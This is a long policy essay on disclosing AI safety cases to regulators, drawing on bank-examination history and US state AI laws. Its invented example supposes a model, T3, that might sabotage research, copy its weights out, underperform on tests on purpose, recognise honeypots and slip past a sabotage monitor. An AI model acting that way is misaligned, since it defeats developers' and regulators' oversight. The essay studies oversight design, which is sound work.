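# Disclosing AI safety cases to regulators: routine summaries and full examination on demand

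## What a safety case is and why regulators rarely read all of it

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. Operators of nuclear plants, petrochemical works and railways write them because a regulator must approve one before licensing the site. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) dates the formal start of the practice to 1965, in the British nuclear industry. It spread after accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s. According to *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024), those accidents turned opinion against the older practice of following design rules, because firms could follow the rules without asking whether the whole installation was safe.

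AI companies took up the idea around 2024. Anthropic and Google DeepMind now refer to safety cases in their safety policies, and other frontier developers (the companies that train the most capable general models) face laws with some similar requirements. Buhl and colleagues favour safety cases but concede that there is little empirical evidence that they work, though most practitioners think they do. Critics say a safety case can give false comfort because an adequate one is very hard to write and to review.

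A complete safety case includes every test, log and internal disagreement behind the argument, which is more than a regulator with a small office can read. A two-page summary is easy to read, but a developer could hide almost anything by leaving it out. How much should a developer hand over routinely, and when should the regulator ask for the rest?

### The parts of a safety case

A safety case has a top claim, a statement that is either true or false, such as "this drone can fly safely in the current wind". The writers support it with sub-claims and an argument for why the top claim follows if the sub-claims hold. They support the sub-claims with evidence such as test results, logs and expert reports. Assumptions are whatever the writers accept without proof.

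Buhl and colleagues add two parts: the scope, meaning the conditions under which the argument is valid, and the objective, meaning how safe is safe enough. In their illustrative sketch, a risk is unacceptable if the system has at least a one in ten million chance per year of causing an event that kills a thousand people or more. The developer bears the burden of proof, and the system counts as unsafe until the argument persuades a reviewer otherwise. A safety case therefore has to explain why good test results are enough, as well as report them.

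A defeater is a fact or doubt that would break the argument. *Defeater Cards* (Gohar, Hunter and colleagues, 2026) gives unexpected wind shear or turbulence higher up as a defeater for the drone claim. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) distinguishes rebutting defeaters, which are reasons to think the claim is false, from undercutting defeaters, which are reasons to doubt the support for it. A gust beyond the drone's limits would rebut the claim, while a broken wind gauge would undercut it because nobody could tell whether the air was calm.

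People building a safety case for their own product tend to overlook reasons it might be wrong. *Assurance 2.0* (2020), a widely used method for writing safety cases, therefore makes a documented search for these reasons, called defeaters, part of the case. Gohar and colleagues found that in practice engineers record defeaters inconsistently and often leave out why they dismissed one. That matters to a regulator because a doubt that the developer considered and rejected may be the most useful thing in the file.

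### An invented example

Tarn is an imaginary frontier developer that has just trained a model called T3. Before releasing it, Tarn wants its engineers to use T3 as a coding agent, a program that writes and runs code with little supervision, on the software that will train its next model. Such internal use is normal. Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues (2026) point out in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* that Anthropic used its Mythos Preview model internally for at least six weeks before announcing it.

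Tarn's top claim is that, for the next three months, using T3 as a coding agent inside Tarn with the listed permissions poses no unacceptable risk that T3 will sabotage Tarn's research or copy its own weights (the numbers that make up the model) out of the company. The three sub-claims follow the scheme that Delaney and colleagues recommend, which borrows means, motive and opportunity from criminal investigation.

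| Sub-claim | Evidence | Assumption | Possible defeater |
|---|---|---|---|
| Means: T3 cannot carry out sabotage covertly | Coding and research benchmarks; told to pursue a side task without writing the plan in its visible reasoning, T3 managed it in 2 of 100 attempts | T3 did its best in the tests | T3 underperformed on purpose |
| Motive: T3 is not inclined to harm Tarn | 1,500 "honeypot" runs, in which T3 appeared to have an unwatched chance to misbehave, with no attempt at sabotage; a log of four occasions when T3 cheated on coding tests | T3 could not tell the honeypots from real work | T3 recognised the honeypots |
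| Opportunity: Tarn's controls would block or catch T3 | The list of permissions; a trial in which testers had T3 attempt 200 acts of sabotage and an automatic monitor caught 194 | Every session passes through the monitor | One team's sessions bypass it |

T3 needs all three of means, motive and opportunity to do harm, so the top claim holds if any one of the sub-claims is true. Suppose a reviewer gives each sub-claim an 80% chance of being true. If the doubts are independent, the chance that all three fail is 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.8%. But independence is a strong assumption. A model that can detect tests could feign weakness on the benchmarks and good behaviour in the honeypots, in which case the means and motive sub-claims would fail together.

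Confidence is harder to sustain within a single sub-claim, because every step there usually has to hold. In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) worked through a fragment of a case about cyberattacks with seven components. To be 95% confident in the whole, they needed 99.3% confidence in each component (0.993 to the seventh power is about 0.95). They doubted that anyone could reach such figures for judgements about future events, and they wanted challengers from outside the company to look for flaws. A weak step deep in the file can therefore undermine a conclusion that looks sound to a regulator reading the first page.

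The bypassed monitor in the last row resembles a real case. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes how a setting meant only for internal use switched off the blocking of dangerous biological content for contractors. It also switched off the logging, so nobody could find the flagged traffic later without going back to the raw transcripts. Anthropic later used another of its models to read every message people had sent, and the model marked 1,197 transcripts as high risk, 757 of them from Anthropic's own teams. Until somebody checked, an honest employee could have written in a summary that the filters were on.

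### The case and the report about it

Older industries long ago stopped expecting officials to approve the whole safety case. In British defence, Defence Standard 00-56 explicitly separates the safety case from the safety case report. *Safety Case and Safety Case Report* (2024), guidance from ASEMS, the Ministry of Defence's online safety manual, quotes both definitions. The safety case is the full argument and body of evidence, which must make a "compelling, comprehensible and valid case" for safety. The safety case report is a shorter document that summarises that argument and evidence and records progress on the safety programme. The UK government's *MASSC Issue 3*, a manual for military aircraft, makes the same distinction.

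The safety case grows from the first concept to disposal, and its parts can be kept in different places. A project produces the safety case report, a snapshot of the case, at milestones such as the start of user trials or entry into service. Only the report is signed, and ASEMS states explicitly that nobody can approve or authorise the body of evidence itself. The case can range from a few pages for low-risk equipment to the volume required for a nuclear licence.

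Two features of the defence arrangement matter for AI. First, under ASEMS, a regulator should get much more technical detail than the executive who signs, with references to the low-level documents so that a reader who doubts a claim can trace it to its source. Second, the report template has a place for assumptions, remaining risk and any counter-evidence that might invalidate the case, along with what the project did about that evidence. A Tarn report that followed this pattern would have to mention the six acts of sabotage that the monitor missed.

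The documents AI developers publish today are closer to the report than to the case, and they are already long. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report is more than a hundred pages, with one appendix entirely redacted. The August edition has 186 pages, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026).

Even at this length, these documents have not been sufficient. The independent evaluator METR (2026) reviewed one section of the February report and objected that Anthropic, in summarising a staff survey, had counted a missing answer as a negative one. A reader who sees only the total cannot notice such an error. METR had more than the public text for its review. Its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* lists the additional material as five redacted passages, a draft of an internal review and answers to more than two dozen questions.

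Feakins and colleagues, who come from safety engineering, worry about a different failure, which their field calls "paper safety": the safety case becomes a bureaucratic exercise that confirms what the company had already decided. They think AI safety cases are prone to this because so many rely on tests run just before deployment and cover little of the decision-making during development. They argue that an aircraft engine is safe because of engineering decisions made throughout its design, and that testing is one step among many. A regulator who sees only a release-day report is therefore seeing the part of the safety work that Feakins and colleagues trust least.

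### Three pressures on how much to disclose

Information asymmetry means that the developer knows more about its system's risks than the regulator does. Suppose Tarn files a summary that accurately states that its monitor caught 97% of sabotage attempts. In the trial data, all six misses came from the twenty longest sessions, which were the most like real engineering work, and the monitor missed 30% of the attempts in those sessions. A regulator with only the summary has no reason to ask about the longest sessions.

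Regulators know even less about models used only inside a company. When a model is released publicly, users, journalists and rival researchers can observe what it does. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, observe that internal models lack this outside scrutiny, so regulators cannot reliably work out for themselves which systems exist. They describe the problem as circular, because "oversight requires information that only oversight could compel". These are reasons for companies to disclose more.

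But a regulator may lack the supervisory capacity, meaning the staff, skill, money and time, to read and examine everything. Reading the 1,500 honeypot transcripts alone, at half an hour each, would take 750 hours, or nearly nineteen weeks for one full-time reader. Tarn's claim covers thirteen weeks, so it would expire before the reader finished, and the transcripts are the evidence for only one sub-claim about one model at one company. Software can do a first pass, but somebody has to check the software. Buhl and colleagues expect reviews of safety cases to be costly for regulators because each needs its own expert judgement, whereas compliance with a fixed rule is often quick to verify.

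If a regulator reads only a tenth of what it receives, receiving the rest helps only if the regulator chooses which tenth to read. This is much of the reason for giving regulators the power to call up records. When Tarn selects the transcripts, the regulator learns what Tarn wants to show, whereas Tarn has to keep all 1,500 in a state it could defend if the regulator selects them after the runs are over.

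Developers also have their own reasons to withhold material. In the public version of its risk report on Mythos Preview, Anthropic said it had removed text that would help people misuse the model or would reveal commercial secrets without enough public benefit. In *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026) accept such concerns and propose giving high-level summaries to the public and sensitive detail to regulators and trusted third parties. This would address secrecy but not the nineteen weeks.

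Regulatory capture is a regulator's drift towards serving the firms it oversees instead of the public. It can happen crudely, through bribery, but a shared outlook is probably the more likely form here. Suppose Tarn counts an act of sabotage as "caught" if the monitor raises an alert within a day, although a copy of the weights could be anywhere by then. An official who learned the subject from Tarn's engineers may never question that definition. In *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, Martino Lena (2026) makes a similar complaint about Europe, where the AI Office can demand documents but still works partly with the developers' own definitions. Nothing requires the companies to disclose their definition of "safe", or when they stop testing, as decisions they made.

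More documents will not fix that, because they will be written in Tarn's vocabulary. Safety cases also have no obvious advantage over fixed rules here. Buhl and colleagues note that subjective review leaves more room for favours and may leave a regulator dependent on industry for expertise, but also that companies may find it easier to influence a regulator when it is writing rules. The power to request records is useless if a captured regulator prefers not to use it, and this is the best reason to make some disclosure automatic.

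### Four answers

One answer is to publish summaries and hold firms to them. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act come close to this. Delaney and colleagues note that these laws require a developer to describe how it manages risk and then follow its own plan, but set no minimum standard for the plan. One advantage of this approach is that it can pass. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a think tank's comparison of state bills up to June 2026, found that modest laws mirroring industry practice passed while the most demanding bills stalled.

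Another option is to require developers to file the full case before release and wait for approval, as nuclear and railway operators do. Oversight then doesn't depend on an official thinking to ask the right question, but someone still has to read the full case.

A regulator could instead routinely receive summaries and have the legal power to obtain any of the underlying material, roughly as bank supervisors do. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), an American proposal, goes further and would place independent examiners inside AI developers, modeled on those at large financial institutions and nuclear power plants.

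The last answer is to have private auditors examine the full record. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that independent experts with deep, secure access check developers' claims and publish their conclusions, partly to avoid relying entirely on governments for technical skill and speed. Regulators would see the unredacted audit reports only in some cases.

These answers can be combined. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a British parliamentary report by the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, lists pre-release safety evidence, powers to access models and independent verification among the gaps to fill. The following sections explain how to carry out a system of routine summaries with on-demand access, from drafting the summary to acting on what examiners find, and compare it with publication, pre-release filing and private audit.

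## How bank supervisors combine filings with examinations

Since the 1860s, American bank supervisors have combined routine filings with the power to inspect everything. Three federal agencies share the work with the states. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) charters national banks, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) insures deposits, and the Federal Reserve supervises some state-chartered banks and the holding companies that own banks.

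Bank supervisors combine filings with examinations because outsiders cannot tell what a bank's assets are worth. In *Is Bank Supervision Fit for Purpose?* (2026), Tarullo, a law professor and former Federal Reserve governor, explains that a balance sheet shows an investor what share of the assets are commercial property loans, but not how carefully the bank made those loans or how far the buildings have lost value since. He adds that a bank's risks can grow quickly because money moves so easily from one use to another.

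### From the quarterly filing to the written findings

The routine filing is the Call Report, which every bank now submits each quarter. It contains hundreds of accounting items, and anyone can read it. Some states made banks report their condition in the early 1800s, but those reports gave only broad totals and left out whatever the directors did not wish to disclose, according to *Loss Underreporting and the Auditing Role of Bank Exams* (Gunther and Moore, 2002). In 1869 Congress empowered the Comptroller to "call" for a full statement several times a year.

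Examiners pay particular attention to the allowance for loan losses, the amount a bank sets aside for loans it expects to go bad. Adding to the allowance is an expense, called a provision, that lowers the bank's reported profit and its capital, the owners' money that absorbs losses before depositors lose anything. The bank makes the first estimate of the allowance, and a bank in difficulty has a reason to make it too low.

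Between examinations, supervisors run the Call Reports through statistical models. Cole and Gunther (1995), in *A CAMEL Rating's Shelf Life*, built one that closely resembles part of the Federal Reserve's own system. It uses seven figures, each as a share of the bank's assets: equity, net income, securities, large certificates of deposit (which customers can withdraw quickly) and three measures of bad loans. The model uses past failures to estimate how much each figure raises or lowers a bank's chance of failing, then ranks every bank each quarter. According to the Chicago Fed article *Early warning models for bank supervision*, supervisors use such rankings to examine deteriorating banks sooner and to send them more experienced examiners.

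Even for banks with good scores, a 1991 law requires an examination every 12 months, or every 18 months for smaller banks in good condition (as of 2023, those with less than $3 billion in assets). *Supervising Failing Banks* (Correia, Luck and Verner, 2025) uses confidential records of more than 200,000 examinations between 2000 and 2023. The average gap between examinations was 415 days. For banks within a year of failure, the gap shrank to 177 days, and the examination lasted 51 days instead of the usual 31.

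Supervisors usually schedule an examination several months ahead. The examiners send the bank a request letter listing the records they want, then have repeated discussions with the bank about what it has provided and what it means. Michael Hsu, who led the OCC until February 2025, writes in an essay for the Systemic Risk Centre (2025) that examinations involve teams of up to a dozen people and can take six to twelve weeks. He is probably describing larger banks than the small ones that make up most of Correia and colleagues' data.

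Since 1997 the Federal Reserve has told examiners to concentrate on whatever poses the greatest risk at each bank, but every examination normally includes a core set of checks. The core checks on lending have twelve main steps, two of them about the allowance for losses. Weak answers lead to further analysis. A bank may have tens of thousands of loans, so examiners read a sample of the files and compare the bank's own grade for each loan with the borrower's payments, accounts and collateral. They also interview managers, because they can learn little from a set of accounts about whether anyone in the bank would notice or stop a bad loan.

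At the end of an examination, the examiners give the bank a rating from 1 (best) to 5 (worst), known as CAMELS after its six components: capital, asset quality, management, earnings, liquidity and sensitivity to market risk. Ratings of 1 and 2 account for 89% of Correia and colleagues' observations. The rating is confidential, as is the accompanying report, which lists the problems that management must fix. Supervisors call the more important ones "matters requiring attention". If the bank does not fix them, the agency can move to public measures such as a written agreement or a cease-and-desist order.

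### The power to see everything

This arrangement would not work if the bank could choose what to show examiners. Section 481 of title 12 of the US Code lets the OCC's examiners make "a thorough examination of all the affairs of the bank" and question its officers and agents under oath, without first suspecting wrongdoing. The other two agencies have similar powers over the banks they examine.

The agencies assign each of the largest banks a dedicated team that monitors it all year. These supervisors talk to the bank's staff frequently, often about matters that no rule addresses. Tarullo stresses how unusual it is that the bank usually complies with what they say, even though most of it has no binding legal force. Hsu proposes varying the intensity of supervision more, with automated monitoring for checklist items and documents, continuous monitoring based on the bank's own risk reports and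 internal audits, and full examinations for outliers and other higher-risk questions.

The rules have loosened since 2025. Tarullo describes President Trump's appointees as taking a light-touch approach and cutting supervisory resources. In October 2025 the OCC and the FDIC proposed to issue "matters requiring attention" only for violations of law and practices that threaten a bank's finances. A month later the Federal Reserve decided that a large bank holding company could count as "well managed" with one deficient rating out of three. The annual examination has survived because a statute requires it. The agencies cannot repeal the statute, but they can still change how closely examiners look and what examiners may demand afterwards. A legislature that wants AI examinations to outlast a change of government should therefore put their minimum frequency in law.

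### What examiners find that filings miss

Examinations are expensive, so they need to produce something that the filings do not. The most direct evidence that they do comes from banks that corrected their filings after examiners visited.

Gunther and Moore compared 25,514 year-end Call Reports from 1996 to 1998, as first published, with the same reports as they stood in May 2000. Among banks examined in the first quarter after the report date, 6.3% had lowered their reported capital, compared with 2.8% of banks that had no examination that year. The share was 18.2% among banks that the first-quarter examiners also downgraded. Upward corrections to capital were rarer and varied little with the timing of the examination, as one would expect if the examiners were finding losses.

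Examiners visit weak banks more often, and weak banks might have corrected their accounts without an examination. Gunther and Moore therefore used the number of quarters left before each bank's next examination was due. This deadline affects when the examiners arrive but gives the bank no other reason to revise an old report. The effect of examinations remained, including when they looked only at banks rated 1 or 2, where supervisors rely most on the filings.

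Banks revised provisions upward in only 336 of the reports, or 1.3%. But when a bank did so after an examination in the first half of the year, its provisions rose on average by more than 0.6% of assets, or $6 million for a bank with $1 billion in assets. Returns fell by more than 0.5% of assets, at a time when the average bank earned about 1.2%. The late 1990s were calm years for banks, and Gunther and Moore expected more hidden losses in a downturn.

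Correia and colleagues, whose data include the 2008 crisis, found that in the five years before a bank failed, its equity fell by about nine percentage points as a share of assets. Roughly four of those points came from revisions to reports the bank had already filed. State and federal examiners take turns examining some banks. Federal examiners tend to be stricter, and these banks revised their reports more often after a federal examination. Because the rotation is fixed in advance, this difference is good evidence that examiners caused some of the revisions.

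Corrections also became slightly more frequent in the two months before an examination. Banks seem to correct their figures when they know someone is about to check them. If AI developers did the same, the prospect of an examination would improve both the summaries and the underlying record, and a regulator would get some benefit even from examinations that found no problems.

Other researchers studied whether investors learned anything from examinations. Berger and Davies (1998), in *The information content of bank examinations*, distinguished three things an examination might reveal: whether the books are accurate, how the regulator will treat the bank, and private facts about the bank's condition. They compared abnormal stock returns around examinations that raised, lowered or kept the bank's rating. The only consistently strong effect was that downgrades revealed bad news investors had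 not known. Ratings are secret, so the news had to reach investors in other ways, and part of it seems to have come through the loan figures in later quarterly reports. DeYoung, Flannery and colleagues (2001), in *The Information Content of Bank Exam Ratings and Subordinated Debt Prices*, found that examinations of large banks also produced information relevant to the value of the parent company's debt that the debt's price did not immediately reflect.

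*Bank Supervision as Information Production* (Beyhaghi, Chae and colleagues, 2026) uses public data to predict the Federal Reserve's ratings of bank holding companies. Six financial ratios explained 68% of the variation, and adding more than twenty other measures, including market data, raised this only to 71%. The remaining 30% or so reflects both what examiners learned in private and how they chose to judge it.

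Part of the gap between actual and predicted ratings appears to reflect examiners' private information, because the gap was smaller when they had less access to the bank. It was 12% smaller when the examination took place off-site, and 15% smaller when the bank was more than fifty miles from the Federal Reserve's office. Part of the gap also comes from the examiner's temperament. An examiner who had been one grade tougher than expected in the past was still about a quarter of a grade tougher in the present, even after controls for the bank and the year. Ratings were also more lenient before crises and stricter after them.

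Examiners may contribute more than the remaining 30%, because some of the 70% is their work too. The public data in the model already contain corrections that earlier examinations forced. A single rating can also miss what examiners do, since a bank could keep its 2 while its examiners found and fixed a serious weakness in its controls.

Stricter examination also has drawbacks. Correia and colleagues used the alternating schedule to compare similar banks during the 2008 crisis. Those that happened to get stricter supervision were 3.2 percentage points more likely to fail, in a sample where 3.4% failed overall. These banks reported more losses, paid smaller dividends and, when they failed, cost the deposit insurance fund less. They also lent less, including in categories where few borrowers defaulted. For AI, the corresponding drawback would be delays to models that were safe, and there is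 no reason to think it would be small.

### How quickly an examination goes out of date

An examination describes a bank at one moment, while filings arrive every quarter. Cole and Gunther asked when a new filing becomes more useful than an old examination. They studied 9,880 banks at the end of 1987, of which 244 failed in the two years from April 1988. They ranked the banks by their latest examination rating and, separately, by the model based on seven figures, which they had fitted to earlier failures. For each ranking, they measured the share of failures that fell in the worst tenth, which would be 10% for a random ranking.

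| Age of the ratings included | Banks | Failures caught by ratings | Failures caught by the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latest quarter only | 2,254 | 89% | 87% |
| Up to two quarters | 4,529 | 88% | 87% |
| Up to three quarters | 6,358 | 78% | 85% |
| Up to four quarters | 7,872 | 73% | 86% |
| Any age | 9,880 | 74% | 88% |

Among the 2,008 banks with the oldest ratings, from 1986 or before, the ratings identified 59% of failures and the model identified 95%. The later journal article, *Predicting Bank Failures* (Cole and Gunther, 1998), reports that a rating becomes noticeably less informative from the second or third quarter after examiners assign it.

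This result is easy to overinterpret, because predicting failure was never the main purpose of the ratings and a five-step scale cannot separate banks very finely. Cole and Gunther also point out that the model depends on the examiners. When examiners make a bank admit its losses, those losses appear in the next Call Report and then enter the model. Nobody knows how well the model would have done if examinations had stopped for several years, because its data would have been less accurate.

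Hirtle and Lopez (1999), in *Supervisory Information and the Frequency of Bank Examinations*, asked whether an old examination still adds information once a supervisor has the latest filing. They used nearly 49,500 full examinations from 1989 to 1995, when the gaps between examinations varied widely. In 1992, for example, one examination in eight came more than four years after the previous one. An examination's private findings stayed useful for between six and twelve quarters. For banks with low ratings, they stayed useful for about three to six quarters, according to the San Francisco Fed's summary of the research, *How Frequently Should Banks Be Examined?*

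The two results are consistent. After about six months, a supervisor who could have only one should prefer the new filing to the old rating. But the old examination still contains information the filing lacks, such as the examiners' view of the bank's controls, and it remains worth consulting for a year or more. Hirtle and Lopez regard their range as an upper limit on the gap between visits, because the old findings are worthless by the end of it. They consider annual examinations reasonable, with more frequent ones for banks in trouble.

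### Where the comparison with AI developers holds

Only a handful of companies train frontier models, so a regulator could afford to give each its own team, as the bank agencies do for the largest banks. That would suit AI better than a visit every 12 or 18 months. Unfortunately, the best statistics are on smaller banks. Correia and colleagues' comparison of strict and lenient supervision covers only state-chartered banks with less than $10 billion in assets. They found that supervisors see most failures coming, but Silicon Valley Bank, which was much larger, had a satisfactory rating shortly before it collapsed in 2023. The evidence from DeYoung and colleagues and from Beyhaghi and colleagues that examinations reveal something at large institutions is more relevant, but it shows less about whether the examinations prevented any harm.

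AI developers are also opaque, probably more so than banks. An investor can compare hundreds of standard figures across thousands of banks. Nobody outside Tarn, the imaginary developer from the previous section, can make such comparisons for T3 while Tarn uses it only internally. The company largely decides what goes into today's AI risk reports, a weakness they share with the bank reports of the early 1800s. If public data explain 70% of a bank's rating, they would presumably explain less of an examiner's rating of T3, and the examiner would have more to add.

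Banks and AI developers have different reasons for secrecy. Beyhaghi and colleagues cite an economic argument that banks need some opacity, because people will use deposits as money only if they do not have to keep asking what backs them. Supervisors then check the banks on everyone's behalf. AI developers need secrecy to protect trade secrets and prevent misuse, but here too somebody with a duty to the public should see the evidence if the public cannot.

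The speed of AI development strengthens the case for frequent contact. Bank ratings began to lose their advantage after two quarters, and a new AI model can change a developer's risks much faster. Examiners who gave several months' notice could arrive after Tarn's thirteen-week safety case had expired, and an annual visit would miss three of every four versions. A dedicated team could follow changes as they happened and save full examinations for claims that stay the same from one model to the next, such as the claim that every session passes through the monitor.

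The Call Report evidence also suggests that frequent filings and examinations depend on each other. A quarterly summary from Tarn would be more current than last year's examination, but its figures would be trustworthy only if examiners sometimes checked where they came from. If examiners discovered how badly Tarn's monitor performed in the longest sessions, and Tarn then had to report its performance in those sessions separately, every later summary would be more informative, including those that nobody examined.

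### What an AI regulator would lack

Bank supervisors organise their work around an agreed measure, capital. Tarullo explains that they need one because a bank's risk of failure, unlike a factory's pollution, cannot be observed, so a rule capping that risk at 1% would be impossible to enforce. Regulators use capital as a stand-in because they can observe it and because more of it allows a bank to survive larger losses. The required amount reflects a decision about how much risk society will accept in return for more lending. Supervisors can then look for practices that comply with the rule on paper but defeat its purpose.

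AI has no such stand-in. The 97% catch rate of Tarn's monitor comes from one staged trial, and no accepted method converts it into an amount of safety or compares it with the rate of another company's monitor. A bank examiner can show that an allowance is too small because accounting standards define what an adequate allowance is. Nothing comparable defines an adequate monitor, so examiners could show that Tarn had miscounted but could not easily show that it had understated its risk.

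Examinations could still be useful despite this. American agencies had been examining banks for more than a century before the first binding capital regulation in 1985. Until then, they used rough ratios as guidelines and relied on judgement. But Tarullo notes that without binding rules, supervisors themselves decided how much risk the public would bear, case by case and probably without much analysis. AI examiners would be in the same position. If they asked Tarn to improve its monitor, Tarn could reasonably ask what catch rate would be enough, and the answer would depend on the examiner's own judgement.

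An agreed measure has limits even in banking. American law requires supervisors to act when a bank's capital falls below set levels, which is known as prompt corrective action. Correia and colleagues found that only about a quarter of failed banks went through this process first. Many became critically short of capital, as the law defines it, only just before they failed, partly because they had not yet recognised the losses in their accounts. A regulator that waited for an official AI metric to cross a set threshold could act too late for the same reason.

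The missing record of failures is harder to work around. Cole and Gunther say that models like theirs typically need 50 to 100 failures to produce accurate forecasts. Even banking has not always had that many, with no more than 20 failures in any year between the mid-1930s and the early 1980s. Frontier AI has no comparable record of disasters from which regulators could learn the warning signs.

As a partial substitute, bank supervisors predict what examiners will find instead of which banks will fail, and some of their models forecast rating downgrades. This works because there are thousands of bank examinations a year. A regulator that examined five AI developers every quarter would complete 20 examinations a year, and would need 25 years to reach 500. Near misses, such as Anthropic's discovery that its biological filters had been off for contractors, could add to the data. But a regulator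 would see only the near misses that somebody noticed, so a model built on them might be worst at detecting the failures that companies overlook. For a long time, then, the regulator would have to decide what should trigger a closer look by reasoning about how things could go wrong, with little statistical support.

Finally, bank supervisors have leverage because banks depend on government approval and insurance. A bank cannot operate without a charter, and it would struggle to attract deposits without federal insurance. A poor supervisory rating raises its insurance premiums. Banks also need permission to merge, and Tarullo observes that they can become much more diligent about supervisors' concerns while a merger application is pending. An AI developer needs no charter to train a model and has no insured deposits. The public also has less of a direct financial stake in an AI developer,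 but Tarullo's other reason for regulating banks, that their failures hurt people outside the bank, applies to AI with little adjustment.

The early history of the OCC shows why a regulator needs milder sanctions as well as severe ones. In the nineteenth century, its only sanction against a national bank that broke the law was to close it. Closure was often out of proportion to the offence and could deprive a town of credit, so the Comptroller frequently held back. The Comptroller had no legal remedy against a bank that was reckless but broke no law. Congress added cease-and-desist orders and powers to remove bank officials in 1966, and fines in 1978. An AI regulator that could only ban models would face the same difficulty if a developer refused to hand over its logs, because a ban would be too severe for a first refusal and the regulator would have no legal power to do anything milder.

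## What AI laws let a regulator see

California, New York and Illinois, the three American states with laws on frontier AI, require large developers to publish some documents and file others in confidence. Those laws do not let officials demand the records behind the documents, whereas a bank examiner can open any file without first suspecting wrongdoing. The European Union's AI Act lets officials demand such records, within limits.

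The state laws share most of their wording, including on whom they cover. They define a frontier model as one that took more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations to train. Most of the duties fall only on "large" frontier developers, which had revenues above $500 million in the previous year. The laws concern catastrophic risk, which they define as a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to more than fifty deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert help with a weapon such as a nuclear or biological one, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading human control. Tarn's worry that T3 might copy its own weights out of the company therefore counts as a catastrophic risk only if the escape could lead to harm on that scale.

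### What California and New York receive

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires large developers to publish a framework and transparency reports. The framework is a developer's general plan for setting danger thresholds, testing models against them, securing the model weights and managing the risks of internal use. A transparency report accompanies each new or substantially modified model. It summarises the developer's risk assessments and their results, and describes the extent to which outside evaluators were involved. The amended RAISE Act, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, imposes nearly identical duties from 1 January 2027.

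Both laws require a transparency report only when a developer deploys a model, which they define as making it available to a third party. Tarn uses T3 only internally, so it would publish no report on it. For models used internally, a large developer must instead send the state a confidential filing every three months with "a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk" from that use. In California the summary goes to the Office of Emergency Services, and in New York to a new office within the Department of Financial Services, the state's bank and insurance regulator.

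Three months is the default. A Californian developer can choose another reasonable schedule by writing to the state, whereas New York's office has to agree to the change. Neither law sets a length or a list of contents for the summary. The summary covers "any" assessment, so a developer that made none would have nothing to summarise. The duty to assess comes indirectly, through the framework, which must cover internal use and which the developer must follow. If Tarn's framework provided for one assessment a year, three of its four quarterly filings might have very little in them.

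The duty to keep records is also narrow. Both laws let a developer black out parts of the documents it publishes to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. The developer must describe what kind of material it removed and why, and keep the unredacted information for five years. This duty doesn't cover Tarn's 1,500 honeypot transcripts or the logs of the six acts of sabotage that its monitor missed, because they were never part of a published document. On the plain words of either law, Tarn could delete them all the day after filing its summary, unless it expected a lawsuit or another law prevented it.

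Tarn can leave information out of the quarterly summary without marking a redaction. Nobody publishes the summary, so the rule that a developer must describe what it removed does not apply. The main legal check is a ban on materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how the developer manages it. The ban has an exception for statements that were reasonable and made in good faith, but none for confidential filings. Tarn's figure of 97% is accurate but might well be misleading, since it doesn't show how badly the monitor did in the longest sessions, though a court could consider this only if somebody found out about those sessions.

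Developers must also report critical safety incidents, within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York. Most types of incident count only if someone has already been harmed. The theft of a model's weights, for example, counts only if it results in death or injury. The exception is when a model deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test and in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk. Tarn would have to report T3 if it did this in real work, but would probably not have to report that one team's sessions had been bypassing the monitor for a month.

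In California, an employee might tell the state instead. SB 53 protects staff who assess or manage the risk of critical incidents if they go to the attorney general with reasonable cause to believe that the company poses a specific and substantial danger to the public, or has broken the law. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal channel, send monthly updates to the person who raised the concern, and report to their directors every quarter. The amended RAISE Act has no equivalent section. An engineer who knew about the long sessions would have the difficult task of deciding whether the sessions amounted to a "specific and substantial danger", when their own job may be at stake.

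### The access clause that New York dropped

The first version of New York's law had an access clause that let the state ask for more. The legislature passed that version in June 2025, and Governor Hochul signed it that December after negotiating a chapter amendment, a follow-up bill that rewrites a new law. She signed the rewrite on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, a client alert from the law firm Wiley. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) quotes Hochul's complaint that the first text lacked "adequate specificity" and explains that the amendments bring New York into line with California. California's law had no access clause, and the rewrite removed New York's.

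The first text, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), required a developer to write a "safety and security protocol" and publish a redacted copy. On request, the developer also had to give the attorney general and the state's homeland security division access to the protocol, "with redactions only to the extent required by federal law". Tarn could have removed its trade secrets from the public copy but not from the one it showed the state.

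This was less than a bank examiner's power, however. The clause covered only the protocol, which is a plan describing the protections and the testing procedure. Another clause made the developer record its tests and results, where reasonably possible, in enough detail for outsiders to repeat the procedure. The developer had to keep those records for as long as the model was in use and five years afterwards, but no clause let the state ask for them. Under the act, officials could have read how Tarn intended to test its monitor but had no right to see what happened in the 200 trials.

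Even so, the duty to keep test records was valuable, because a subpoena (a legal order to produce documents or testify) can only obtain records that still exist. The rewrite removed that duty as well.

It made several other changes that affect what the state would learn about a company like Tarn. The first text counted a developer's own use of a model as deployment, unless the developer was using it to train or develop "the frontier model" or to evaluate that model or others. Tarn wants to use T3 to write software for a different model, so Tarn would probably have needed a published protocol and appropriate safeguards before starting. The first text also made a critical failure of technical or administrative controls a reportable incident if it gave clear evidence of increased risk, which might have covered the bypassed monitor. It also banned knowing omissions that were materially misleading,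 while the amended version mentions only statements.

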